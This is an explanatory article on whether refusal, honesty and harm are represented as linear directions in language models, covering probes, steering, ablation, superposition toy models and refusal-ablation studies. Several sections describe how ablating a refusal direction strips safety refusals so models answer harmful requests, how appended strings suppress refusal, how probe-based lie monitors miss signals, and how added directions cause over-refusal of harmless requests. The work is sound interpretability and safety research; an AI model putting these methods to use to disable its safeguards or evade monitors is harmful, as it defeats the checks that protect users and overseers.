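# The limits of linear accounts of refusal, honesty and harmlessness in language models

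## Directions, probes, steering and ablation

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, answer truthfully and avoid helping people do harm. A network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A popular account among interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network while it runs, is that directions in this space control these behaviours. On this account, pushing the point one way makes the model refuse, and pushing it the opposite way makes the model comply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), the best-known case, reports such a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Other groups have reported directions for truthfulness, sentiment and sycophancy (telling users what they want to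 hear).

If the linear account is right, a developer could strengthen refusal by adding one vector, with no retraining, and a monitor could detect dishonesty from the activations even when the model's text shows no sign of it. Mallen and Belrose (2023) tested a small version of such monitoring in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on maths questions whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple probes still recovered the correct answer from the activations. But an attacker who can download a model's weights can also delete its refusal direction. If the account is only partly right, a monitor built on it will miss some lies, and a safety fix built on it will have unintended effects.

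### Four operations on an activation

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. That vector, at a given layer and token, is the activation. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the activation entering layer l, aₗ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and mₗ is the output of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The running total x is the residual stream. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A direction r̂ in the space of activations is a vector of length one, and r̂ᵀx, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, is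 how far x extends along r̂.

The usual way to find a direction is to compare averages. Researchers run the model on prompts that show a property and on prompts that do not, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

r = μ₊ − μ₋,  r̂ = r / ‖r‖

A difference-in-means direction is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. For refusal, the two sets are typically harmful and harmless requests. Braun used matched pairs instead. A typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the model processes it twice, once with the impatient answer already filled in and once with the patient one. The average difference in activations over 250 such pairs gives a direction for short-sightedness.

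A linear probe turns a direction into a detector:

p(x) = wᵀx + b, with the property judged present if p(x) > 0

One can set w = r̂ and put the threshold halfway between the two means. More often, an optimiser fits w and b to labelled activations, and it will use any pattern that helps separate the labels, whether or not the model uses it.

The other two operations change the activation while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

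x ← x + αr

The strength α is the experimenter's choice, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

x ← x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Ablation sets r̂ᵀx, the activation's component along the direction, to zero for every input. Steering shifts all activations by the same amount, whereas ablation shifts each by an amount that depends on its original component. Ablation also uses zero as the neutral value. If harmless prompts normally have a component of 5, ablation shifts their activations too, possibly to values that later layers rarely received in training. Arditi and colleagues add their direction at one layer but ablate it at every layer, because later layers could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

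EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post from a non-profit research group, gives a mathematical reason to prefer difference-in-means to other recipes. It considers a model whose own version of a concept is unknown, and assumes only that the linear predictor for the model's concept, βᵀx + α, does better on the researcher's labels than a constant guess. Then βᵀr > 0, where r is the difference-in-means direction. Adding r therefore moves the model's concept the intended way even when the labels are noisy, or when the model relies on a correlate of the concept the researcher had in mind, and no other direction has a better worst case. Ablating r makes the two class means equal, after which no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on those labels. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect on one concept, without limiting what else changes, and it assumes that a useful linear predictor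 exists.

### Five claims

"Refusal is a direction" can mean any of five things, and an experiment that supports one of them may have no bearing on the others.

| Claim | What it states | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A weighted sum of the activation reveals the property | A linear probe, on inputs unlike its training set |
| Sufficiency | Adding the direction produces the behaviour | Steering |
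| Necessity | Without the direction the behaviour disappears | Ablation |
| Uniqueness | No other direction controls the behaviour | A search for further directions, including after ablation |
| Specificity | Changing the direction changes nothing else | Measurement of other behaviours during steering and ablation |

Readability is the easiest claim to support and the easiest to overrate. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also train probes on random labels as a control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews this practice. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A signal is weakly decodable if the probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if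 the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after the experimenter has altered the input so that the right answer changes. Neither establishes that the model uses the signal. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes readable signals that may be epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations but with no causal connection to the output.

The components a probe reads can differ greatly from those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to compare the components that line up with the probe with those the model relies on. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating components that the probe shared with the model flipped the output in up to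 27% of cases, against 6% for equally large sets of probe-only components and 1% for random ones. The probe therefore included some causal components among many that were not, and its weights alone did not distinguish them.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found a partial remedy, which was to restrict probes to directions in which a change has a large effect on later computation. Steering with these probes worked much better than steering with ordinary ones, particularly in early and middle layers, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Weak steering with a probe's weight vector is therefore poor evidence that no good steering direction exists.

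A signal can also be necessary for a model's full performance without being sufficient to correct its errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied failures on medical questions. A probe could read the relevant signal, and erasing that signal lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model made some use of it. But adding a fixed vector did not correct the errors.

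Even a direction that passes both tests may not be the only one. For example, one direction in an early layer might mark a request as harmful and cause a second direction to appear in a later layer and produce the refusal. Adding either direction would trigger a refusal and ablating either would prevent it, so each would be necessary and sufficient. Alternatively, two directions might each trigger refusal independently. Ablating one would then leave the behaviour in place, and a researcher who tried only steering would not learn of the other. Both cases are plausible for refusal, because *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that found cones of refusal directions and a separate direction for harmfulness, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

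Specificity takes the most work to establish, because it claims that nothing else changes, and a researcher can only measure some other behaviours and report that those did not change. Any of the five claims can also hold on average without holding for every input. For example, a vector that raises refusal on average may lower it on a sizeable minority of prompts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

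The particular claims about refusal or honesty rest on a general one, the linear representation hypothesis. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that people use the name for two statements. The weak form is that a network represents some of its features (roughly, the properties of the input that it keeps track of) as directions, and the strong form is that it represents all of them that way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and later wrote that the essay's title should have been more confident.

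The difference matters for safety because one proposed strategy is to list all of a model's features and check whether any is dangerous. If we can rely only on the weak form, a long, accurate list could still leave out dangerous features.

The weak form is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some" features it covers. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose that a claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and should say whether it is about the formation of a representation (a probe can read it) or its use (an intervention on it changes the output as predicted). By this standard, evidence that sentiment is a direction in one model gives little support to the claim that honesty is a direction in another. The strong form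 would justify that inference, but Engels, Michaud and others have found features that contradict it, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

A further ambiguity concerns what "linear" applies to. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis as a claim about sums: an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Probing studies need only the claim that a weighted sum of the activation recovers each feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these linear representation and linear accessibility. With feature values z₁ to zₘ, they read:

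x = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ  (representation)

bᵢᵀx ≈ zᵢ for every i  (accessibility)

Each feature has a vector aᵢ that writes it into the activation and a vector bᵢ that reads it out, and the two can differ. Putting the sum into the probe shows why:

bᵢᵀx = zᵢ(bᵢᵀaᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢᵀaⱼ)

The second term is interference from other features. It is small only if the reading vector bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing vectors, which may require turning bᵢ away from its own writing vector aᵢ. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which aᵢ and bᵢ are almost perpendicular and the probes still work. If all the vectors have length close to one, however, aᵢ and bᵢ must nearly coincide. Steering should use the writing vector and detection should use the reading vector, so the poor record of probe weights as steering vectors is partly to be expected from the linear algebra.

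An activation can be a sum of feature vectors even if no linear probe can recover the features' values accurately, and accurate linear probes don't imply that the activation is such a sum. If k features out of m are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover their values from about k log(m/k) dimensions, but a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly with k². Increasing k tenfold therefore multiplies the dimensions needed by about ten for a nonlinear decoder and about a hundred for a linear one.

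Features can be read exactly from an activation without being components that add up to it. Suppose an activation is (h, t), where h is harm and t is topic, and a later layer uses their sum, s = h + t. Taking the dot product of the activation with (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) gives h, t and s exactly. But multiplying each vector by its feature's value and adding the results gives (2h + t, h + 2t), which is not the activation, because it counts the same content twice. The network uses s, but s can't be removed from the activation without changing h or t. An accurate probe is therefore not evidence that its direction is a separate component.

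### A side effect in a linear system

Two dimensions are enough to show how an intervention can go wrong with no nonlinearity anywhere. Let harm lie along (1,0) and topic along (0,1), and let the topic be chemistry. A researcher collects harmful prompts, many of them about poisons and explosives, and harmless ones about everyday matters. The harmful prompts average (2,1) and the harmless ones (0,0), so that

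r = (2,1),  r̂ = (2,1)/√5

The true harm direction is (1,0). The extracted direction also has a chemistry component, because the two sets of prompts differed in subject as well as in harm.

Now a student asks an innocent chemistry question, with activation (0,3). Its component along r̂ is 3/√5, and ablation gives

(0,3) − (3/5)(2,1) = (−1.2, 2.4)

The prompt contained no harm, but ablation weakened its topic by a fifth and pushed its harm coordinate below that of the average harmless prompt. Ablating a purely harmful activation, (3,0), gives (0.6, −1.2), so some harm remains and the topic coordinate is no longer zero. Steering has the same problem, because adding r to a neutral activation adds one unit of chemistry for every two units of harm.

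Detection with r can also go wrong. The average harmful prompt has a score rᵀx of 5 and the average harmless prompt has a score of 0, so a threshold halfway between them is 2.5. The student's question scores 3, so the probe classifies it as harmful. A model that refused based on this score would turn down a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

EleutherAI's guarantee still holds. Ablation moves the harmful average to (0,0), where the harmless average already was, so a linear probe can no longer read the researcher's labels at all. But ablation has removed the whole difference between the two sets of prompts, which included chemistry as well as harm. In this example, better data would fix the problem. If the harmless prompts had contained as much chemistry as the harmful ones, with an average of (0,1), then r would have been (2,0), and ablation would have left the student's question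 unchanged.

Even with enough data to find the harm direction exactly, ablating it can weaken other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Suppose the harm direction is (1, 0) and the model stores the topic along (0.6, 0.8). A topic-only activation of strength 3 is (1.8, 2.4), and ablating harm turns it into (0, 2.4). A later layer that projects onto the topic direction now gets 1.92 instead of 3. A network in superposition, meaning one that stores more concepts than it has dimensions, cannot avoid overlaps like this.

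### Three kinds of failure

When steering or probing works poorly, the cause may be a faulty direction, a behaviour that depends on several directions, or a representation that is not linear. These problems can look similar but require very different fixes.

A direction is usually faulty because it was badly estimated, as with the chemistry prompts, but a well-estimated direction that overlaps with other concepts causes similar problems. The linear account can be entirely correct in both cases. Matched prompts, more data or a constrained probe may fix a bad estimate. Overlap requires an intervention that compensates for the other concepts.

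When a behaviour involves several directions, a good estimate of one may still be incomplete, so that ablating it leaves some of the behaviour behind, or a probe trained on one kind of lie misses another. Researchers then need a set of directions or a subspace instead of a single vector, but they can still add, project and take weighted sums. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah distinguishes between features having only one dimension and features behaving linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers the second property much deeper. Most interpretability work can adapt to features with several dimensions with little change, but if features do not add and scale, the field has to reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights. Representing the weekdays as a circle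 is therefore not automatically a failure of linearity, since a two-dimensional feature can still add and scale.

A property is truly nonlinear when no weighted sum of readings along fixed directions captures it. For example, suppose one coordinate is +1 for infection and −1 for vaccination, and the other is +1 for promoting and −1 for preventing. Requests to promote infection (1,1) or prevent vaccination (−1,−1) are harmful, while requests to prevent infection (1,−1) or promote vaccination (−1,1) are harmless. Both groups average (0,0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction, and by EleutherAI's theorem no linear predictor beats a constant guess. Harm here is the product of the two coordinates, so adding more prompts or a second linear probe will not help.

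Such a verdict holds only for a particular layer and a particular description of the feature. A later layer may compute the product and store it along its own direction. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. A piece's colour depends jointly on who owns it and whose turn it is, the same pattern as in the infection example. The apparent nonlinearity disappeared once the researchers labelled the pieces by owner.

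## Toy models in which concepts become directions

Researchers expected to find directions in language models long before anyone reported one for refusal. In word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that we should expect such directions. A network does most of its arithmetic by multiplying vectors by matrices. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature in one step if the previous layer stored that feature along a direction. Otherwise, the network would need extra layers to decode it. Directions may also help a network generalise, because what it learns about one direction can carry over to new combinations.

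These arguments make it likely that models represent concepts as directions, but they don't show that any particular concept is represented this way. Researchers can use small models, in which they know every concept in advance, to learn what else has to be true for the idea to work.

### Two features in one dimension

The model that Elhage and colleagues built starts with a list x of m feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The network compresses the list into d numbers, with d smaller than m, and then tries to rebuild it:

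h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i, and the network reads the feature back using the same column. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

Every feature in this model is a direction by construction, because h is a weighted sum of the columns of W. We can use the model to study how many directions a network will pack into a small space and how much they interfere with each other, but not to test whether networks represent concepts as directions.

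Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly this form, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term rewards the network for storing a feature at full length, and the second penalises overlap between features. In this linear version, storing more than d features never reduces the loss. The ReLU weakens the overlap penalty by cutting off negative interference. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

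The smallest case has two features, one dimension and weights W = [1, −1]. With b = 0,

h = x₁ − x₂,  x̂ = (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁))

If only the first feature is active, as in x = (0.75, 0), then h = 0.75 and the output is (0.75, 0), which matches the input. If only the second is active, h is negative and the network again recovers the input exactly. But x = (1, 1) gives h = 0 and an output of (0, 0), so two fully active features look the same as none. When both features are active by different amounts, the output keeps only the difference, so (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 0).

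Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose they matter equally and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. A network that stores only the first feature, and always guesses the average for the second, has an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. The opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active, and its expected error is p²/3. Of these two options, the pair has the lower expected error whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05 its error is about 19 times smaller, but if both features are always active its error is four times larger.

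If the first feature in the same example is refusal and the second is a concept that almost never accompanies it, ablating the only dimension erases both. Steering away from refusal, from h = 0 to h = −1, turns the other concept on at full strength. Elhage and colleagues warned that in superposition one can't simply remove a direction, even one known to be a feature. They also warned against detecting manipulation by measuring how closely an activation resembles earlier examples of deception, because unrelated features can overlap with the deception direction.

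*Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that superposition occurs in real networks, but is much more tentative about whether the pentagons and other shapes do. A network may also leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model with equally important features, distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which some features have vectors of almost zero length. Probes and steering vectors are of little use for a concept that the network has not stored.

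### How many features fit

The two-feature code fails when both features are active, so the number of features active at once should limit how many a network can store. The gap between linear and nonlinear reading that Garg and colleagues found comes from bounds on d, the number of dimensions needed to store m features with at most k active. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

| How the features are read | Dimensions needed |
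|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Weighted sums only | at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k); k² log m is enough |

The k² arises because interference from active features adds up. If a probe may be wrong by at most ε and k features are active, the interference stays within this limit when each pair of feature vectors overlaps by less than ε/k. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so doubling k halves the permitted overlap and requires four times as many dimensions. Increasing the total number of features, m, requires far fewer extra dimensions because d grows only with the logarithm of m, so squaring m only doubles the dimensions in the upper bound.

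A single layer can therefore hold exponentially many features and keep all of them readable by linear probes. This supports the linear account, but it requires k to stay small as m grows. If every feature has the same fixed chance of being active, k grows in proportion to m. Elhage and colleagues calculated that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to d, even if the features are read nonlinearly.

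Garg and colleagues proved that the ReLU does not close the gap, even though it made superposition worthwhile. Their lower bound still holds, up to constant factors, when the probe only has to detect whether a feature is present and may add a constant and apply any increasing activation function. Such a function can suppress weak interference, but if an input without the feature scores higher than one with it, the function cannot correct their order.

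The bounds also require accurate reading for every combination of k features. A network that makes mistakes only on rare combinations could use fewer dimensions with little increase in training loss. Such mistakes matter more in a safety monitor, because an attacker can search for the combinations on which it fails.

A network could instead use a code that isn't linear. Elhage and colleagues give an example that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

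t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

Here ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal digit gives x rounded down to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give y. No linear probe can read y from t, because y rises from 0 to 1 and drops back ten times as t increases. A smoothed version of this code performed better than linear compression on features that were always active. Elhage and colleagues still doubted that networks use such codes widely, because the codes are hard to learn, require many neurons and must be decoded before most later computation. They described this as intuition and left the question open.

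### Concepts that occur together

Real concepts are correlated. A request for help with a bomb, for example, involves harm, chemistry and probably refusal. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features always occur together, their toy networks represented the two at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, the networks merged features a and b into one direction, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. If a layer of a language model merged harm and refusal in this way, no intervention on that layer could change one without the other.

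In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of network real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Overlap between related words often helped the network reconstruct them. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word present, but in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. "December" likewise contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative constant suppressed false positives when related words appeared without the word itself.

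For steering, this means a concept's own direction may be too weak to produce the concept by itself. Adding the "Beatles" vector to an otherwise empty activation would hardly make this network output "Beatles", although the same vector would work much better in a passage about Liverpool bands. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder.

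Correlations can also explain some of the curved shapes that seem to contradict the linear account. January tends to appear near February and December, and the network placed the twelve month vectors in a circle. The months were still separate features, and a linear decoder recovered them almost perfectly. Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. It arranged them as a map even though neighbouring cities did not appear together more often than distant ones, because it had stored each city's two coordinates. Its accuracy was 98% originally, 93% when only the coordinate directions were kept, and 22% when they were removed. A map or a circle may therefore consist of many correlated concepts or of one two-dimensional quantity, and linear methods still worked in both examples.

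The data may determine which concepts overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared small networks trained from ten different random starting points. The similarity of their feature arrangements was 0.17–0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80–0.92 when correlations ran through the whole set of inputs. If the same holds in language models, steering could cause the same side effects in models trained separately on similar text.

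### A truth direction that the network has to compute

In all these models the researchers supply the concepts as inputs. But a network has to work out whether a statement is true before it can store the answer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to show how this could happen.

Each four-token training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random, as in "France, Rome, Italy, Lima". No special words or style mark the false examples, but the network can use the first attribute to determine how much weight to give its stored facts when it predicts the second.

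A network that ignores this clue has to hedge. After "Italy" it gives "Rome" a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest over every attribute. A network that has checked the first pair can be certain of "Rome" in a true sequence and spread its guesses evenly in a false one. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving on the last token is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

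This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, and nothing at ρ = 1.

In the simplest version, each token has its own coordinate, and the attention block applies a learned matrix to every token so far and averages the results. After training, the matrix adds "predict Paris" and subtracts "France" when the token is "France", and it adds "France" and subtracts "predict Paris" when the token is "Paris". The terms from a true pair such as "France, Paris" therefore largely cancel out, while "France, Rome" leaves minus "France", plus "Italy", plus "predict Paris" and minus "predict Rome".

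At this stage, no direction represents truth yet. Each activation is the sum of a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute, so the activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". No weighted sum can therefore score both true pairs above both false ones. The example of promoting or preventing infection and vaccination had the same structure.

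The network then applies layer normalisation, which rescales every activation to the same length. Suppose an activation has two fixed parts of size 1, one for the current token and one for its position. If a true pair cancels completely, the activation has length √2, and normalisation shrinks the position part to 0.71. If a false pair leaves four terms of size 0.5, the length is √3 and the position part becomes 0.58. A threshold on the position part therefore separates true pairs from false ones. The rescaling also magnifies the next prediction less after a false pair than after a true one, which gives the network the lower confidence it needs after a false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this circuit allows linear separation after normalisation but not before it.

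They then trained a one-layer network with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, at ρ = 0.99, with all of its weights trainable. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and by then it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false sequences. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident after a false pair. As in the simple version, probes could separate true from false only after normalisation.

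Theory and experiment differ at ρ = 1, when training contains no false sequences. With attention fixed as an even average, the simple version still develops the circuit and can separate false sequences from true ones, even though it has never seen a false one. The fully trained network developed no truth direction at ρ = 1, although it did at 0.999. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that it learns to attend only to the second subject, so the first pair no longer affects the prediction. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the direction still develops with trainable attention at lower values of ρ. A possible reason, based on the loss formula, is that checking the first pair reduces the loss whenever some sequences are false.

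The theory also assumes that false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is labelled false even though the report is true.

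Results from larger models fit the account of the data better than the circuit. Small transformers trained on English sentences, paired so that both were true or both false, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model, the correct ending of a sentence was 4.55 times less likely after false statements than after true ones. Steering with the difference-in-means direction for truth tended to raise its probability again. But Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training, showed no sign that normalisation created the truth direction. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers and began to strengthen before the model had finished memorising.

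"Truth" in the toy model also means agreement with the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, so a network trained mostly on a popular misconception would classify the misconception as true. The model includes no speaker who knows the answer but says something else, so it explains at most part of what an honesty probe would need to detect.

### Assumptions and predictions

Judging from the toy models, the simplest linear account rests on five assumptions, each with a consequence that researchers can test in full-size models. If the effects of doubling or combining interventions do not add up as predicted below, even in internal readings, linearity itself is in doubt. The other predictions can fail even when the network is entirely linear at the layer in question, as with the harm direction that had also captured chemistry.

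| Assumption | Form it takes in the toy models | Observable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension per concept | Each feature is one number, stored along one column of W | After ablation of the concept's direction, no other direction reveals or controls the concept |
| Independence | Features switch on independently of one another | Side effects are small and unsystematic, and do not concentrate on related concepts |
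| Sparsity | Few features are active at once | Probes and steering work on ordinary prompts and get worse as a prompt combines more concepts |
| Additive readout | Weighted sums both store and read the features | Doubling a steering vector doubles the change in a linear reading at that layer, and two vectors together have the sum of their separate effects |
| Fixed meaning across contexts | The same W applies to every input, and a feature's meaning does not depend on the other features | A direction found on one set of prompts has the same effect on other topics, in other languages and later in a conversation |

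## Ablation experiments: one refusal direction or several

Experiments on refusal directly test the assumption that models represent each concept along one dimension. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which leaves open whether other directions could also control refusal. Researchers have since found other such directions, which raises the question of whether they are separate mechanisms.

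### One direction in 13 models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They took the difference in means at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts between the request and the reply. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidate directions. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to pick the candidate whose ablation best removed refusal and whose addition best caused it, with little other change in the model's outputs. They ignored the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only block the words that usually open a refusal.

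To test whether refusal depends on the chosen direction, Arditi and colleagues ablated it and gave each model 100 new harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether an answer was harmful, because the two measures can give different results. When they asked an ablated Llama-3 model for proof that the Earth is flat, it offered to help and then explained why the Earth is round.

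Another test was whether the refusal direction alone could cause refusal. Adding it to the models' activations while they answered 100 harmless instructions made them begin to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, and its response stated that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction also tracks refusal when nobody edits the activations. Adding certain strings after a harmful request can stop a model from refusing. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the activation's component along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This suggests that the model itself uses the direction, though the evidence comes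 from one string in one small model.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe its effect, and accept that it could represent harm or danger instead. Other studies have found that models represent these separately from refusal.

### Refusals that survived ablation

The ablated Llama-2 models complied with far fewer harmful requests when they had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. Meta's default prompt for Llama-2 includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated 7-billion-parameter model complied with 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with the default one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The ablated Qwen models complied with roughly 75–85% with or without a system prompt.

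Arditi and colleagues first suspected the wording of the system prompts, since Qwen's default only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when they gave Llama-2's prompt to the ablated Qwen models, compliance barely changed, falling from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version. They then tried 12 system prompts on both 7-billion-parameter models. Compliance averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points).

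The refusal direction is therefore not necessary for every refusal in Llama-2. The model may have another route to refusal that a system prompt activates. Or it may follow instructions, including an instruction to be safe, through mechanisms largely unrelated to its usual refusals. Either way, a result obtained without a system prompt doesn't carry over to the same model with one.

### The effect on truthfulness

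As a side effect, ablation lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, in all 13 models. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family and by up to 5.9 points in the smaller ones. But on tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic, the largest models' scores changed by at most 1.5 points, and some rose.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which a model with safety training may answer more cautiously. Earlier researchers had seen the same drop in TruthfulQA accuracy after removing safety training by further fine-tuning. If this is the whole explanation, the drop comes from removing refusal itself, and ablating any direction that removes refusal should lower accuracy by about as much.

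Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a direction that costs less. Instead of comparing averages, they started from a random vector and adjusted it repeatedly towards three goals. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. A difference in means takes no account of the last goal, except when researchers choose among candidates. The optimised direction removed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, and TruthfulQA scores fell less in all seven models:

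| Model | Unmodified | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, the optimised direction avoided 40% of the loss, though the reduction ranged from 0.3 points in Qwen 2.5 3B to 4.6 in the 14B model. The avoided loss came from the particular vector used, much as ablation weakened the chemistry content of an innocent question in the earlier two-dimensional example. The remaining loss may be inseparable from refusal, or a better search might reduce it further.

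### Concept cones

The same search can look for a whole region of refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ such that every non-negative combination of them controls refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

They call the set of all such vectors a concept cone. With two basis vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is an eighth of three-dimensional space. They exclude negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal.

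Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but as they added dimensions, the cones' quality declined and more of the sampled directions had little effect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the decline was faster in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for perpendicular refusal directions, since an activation has 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions.

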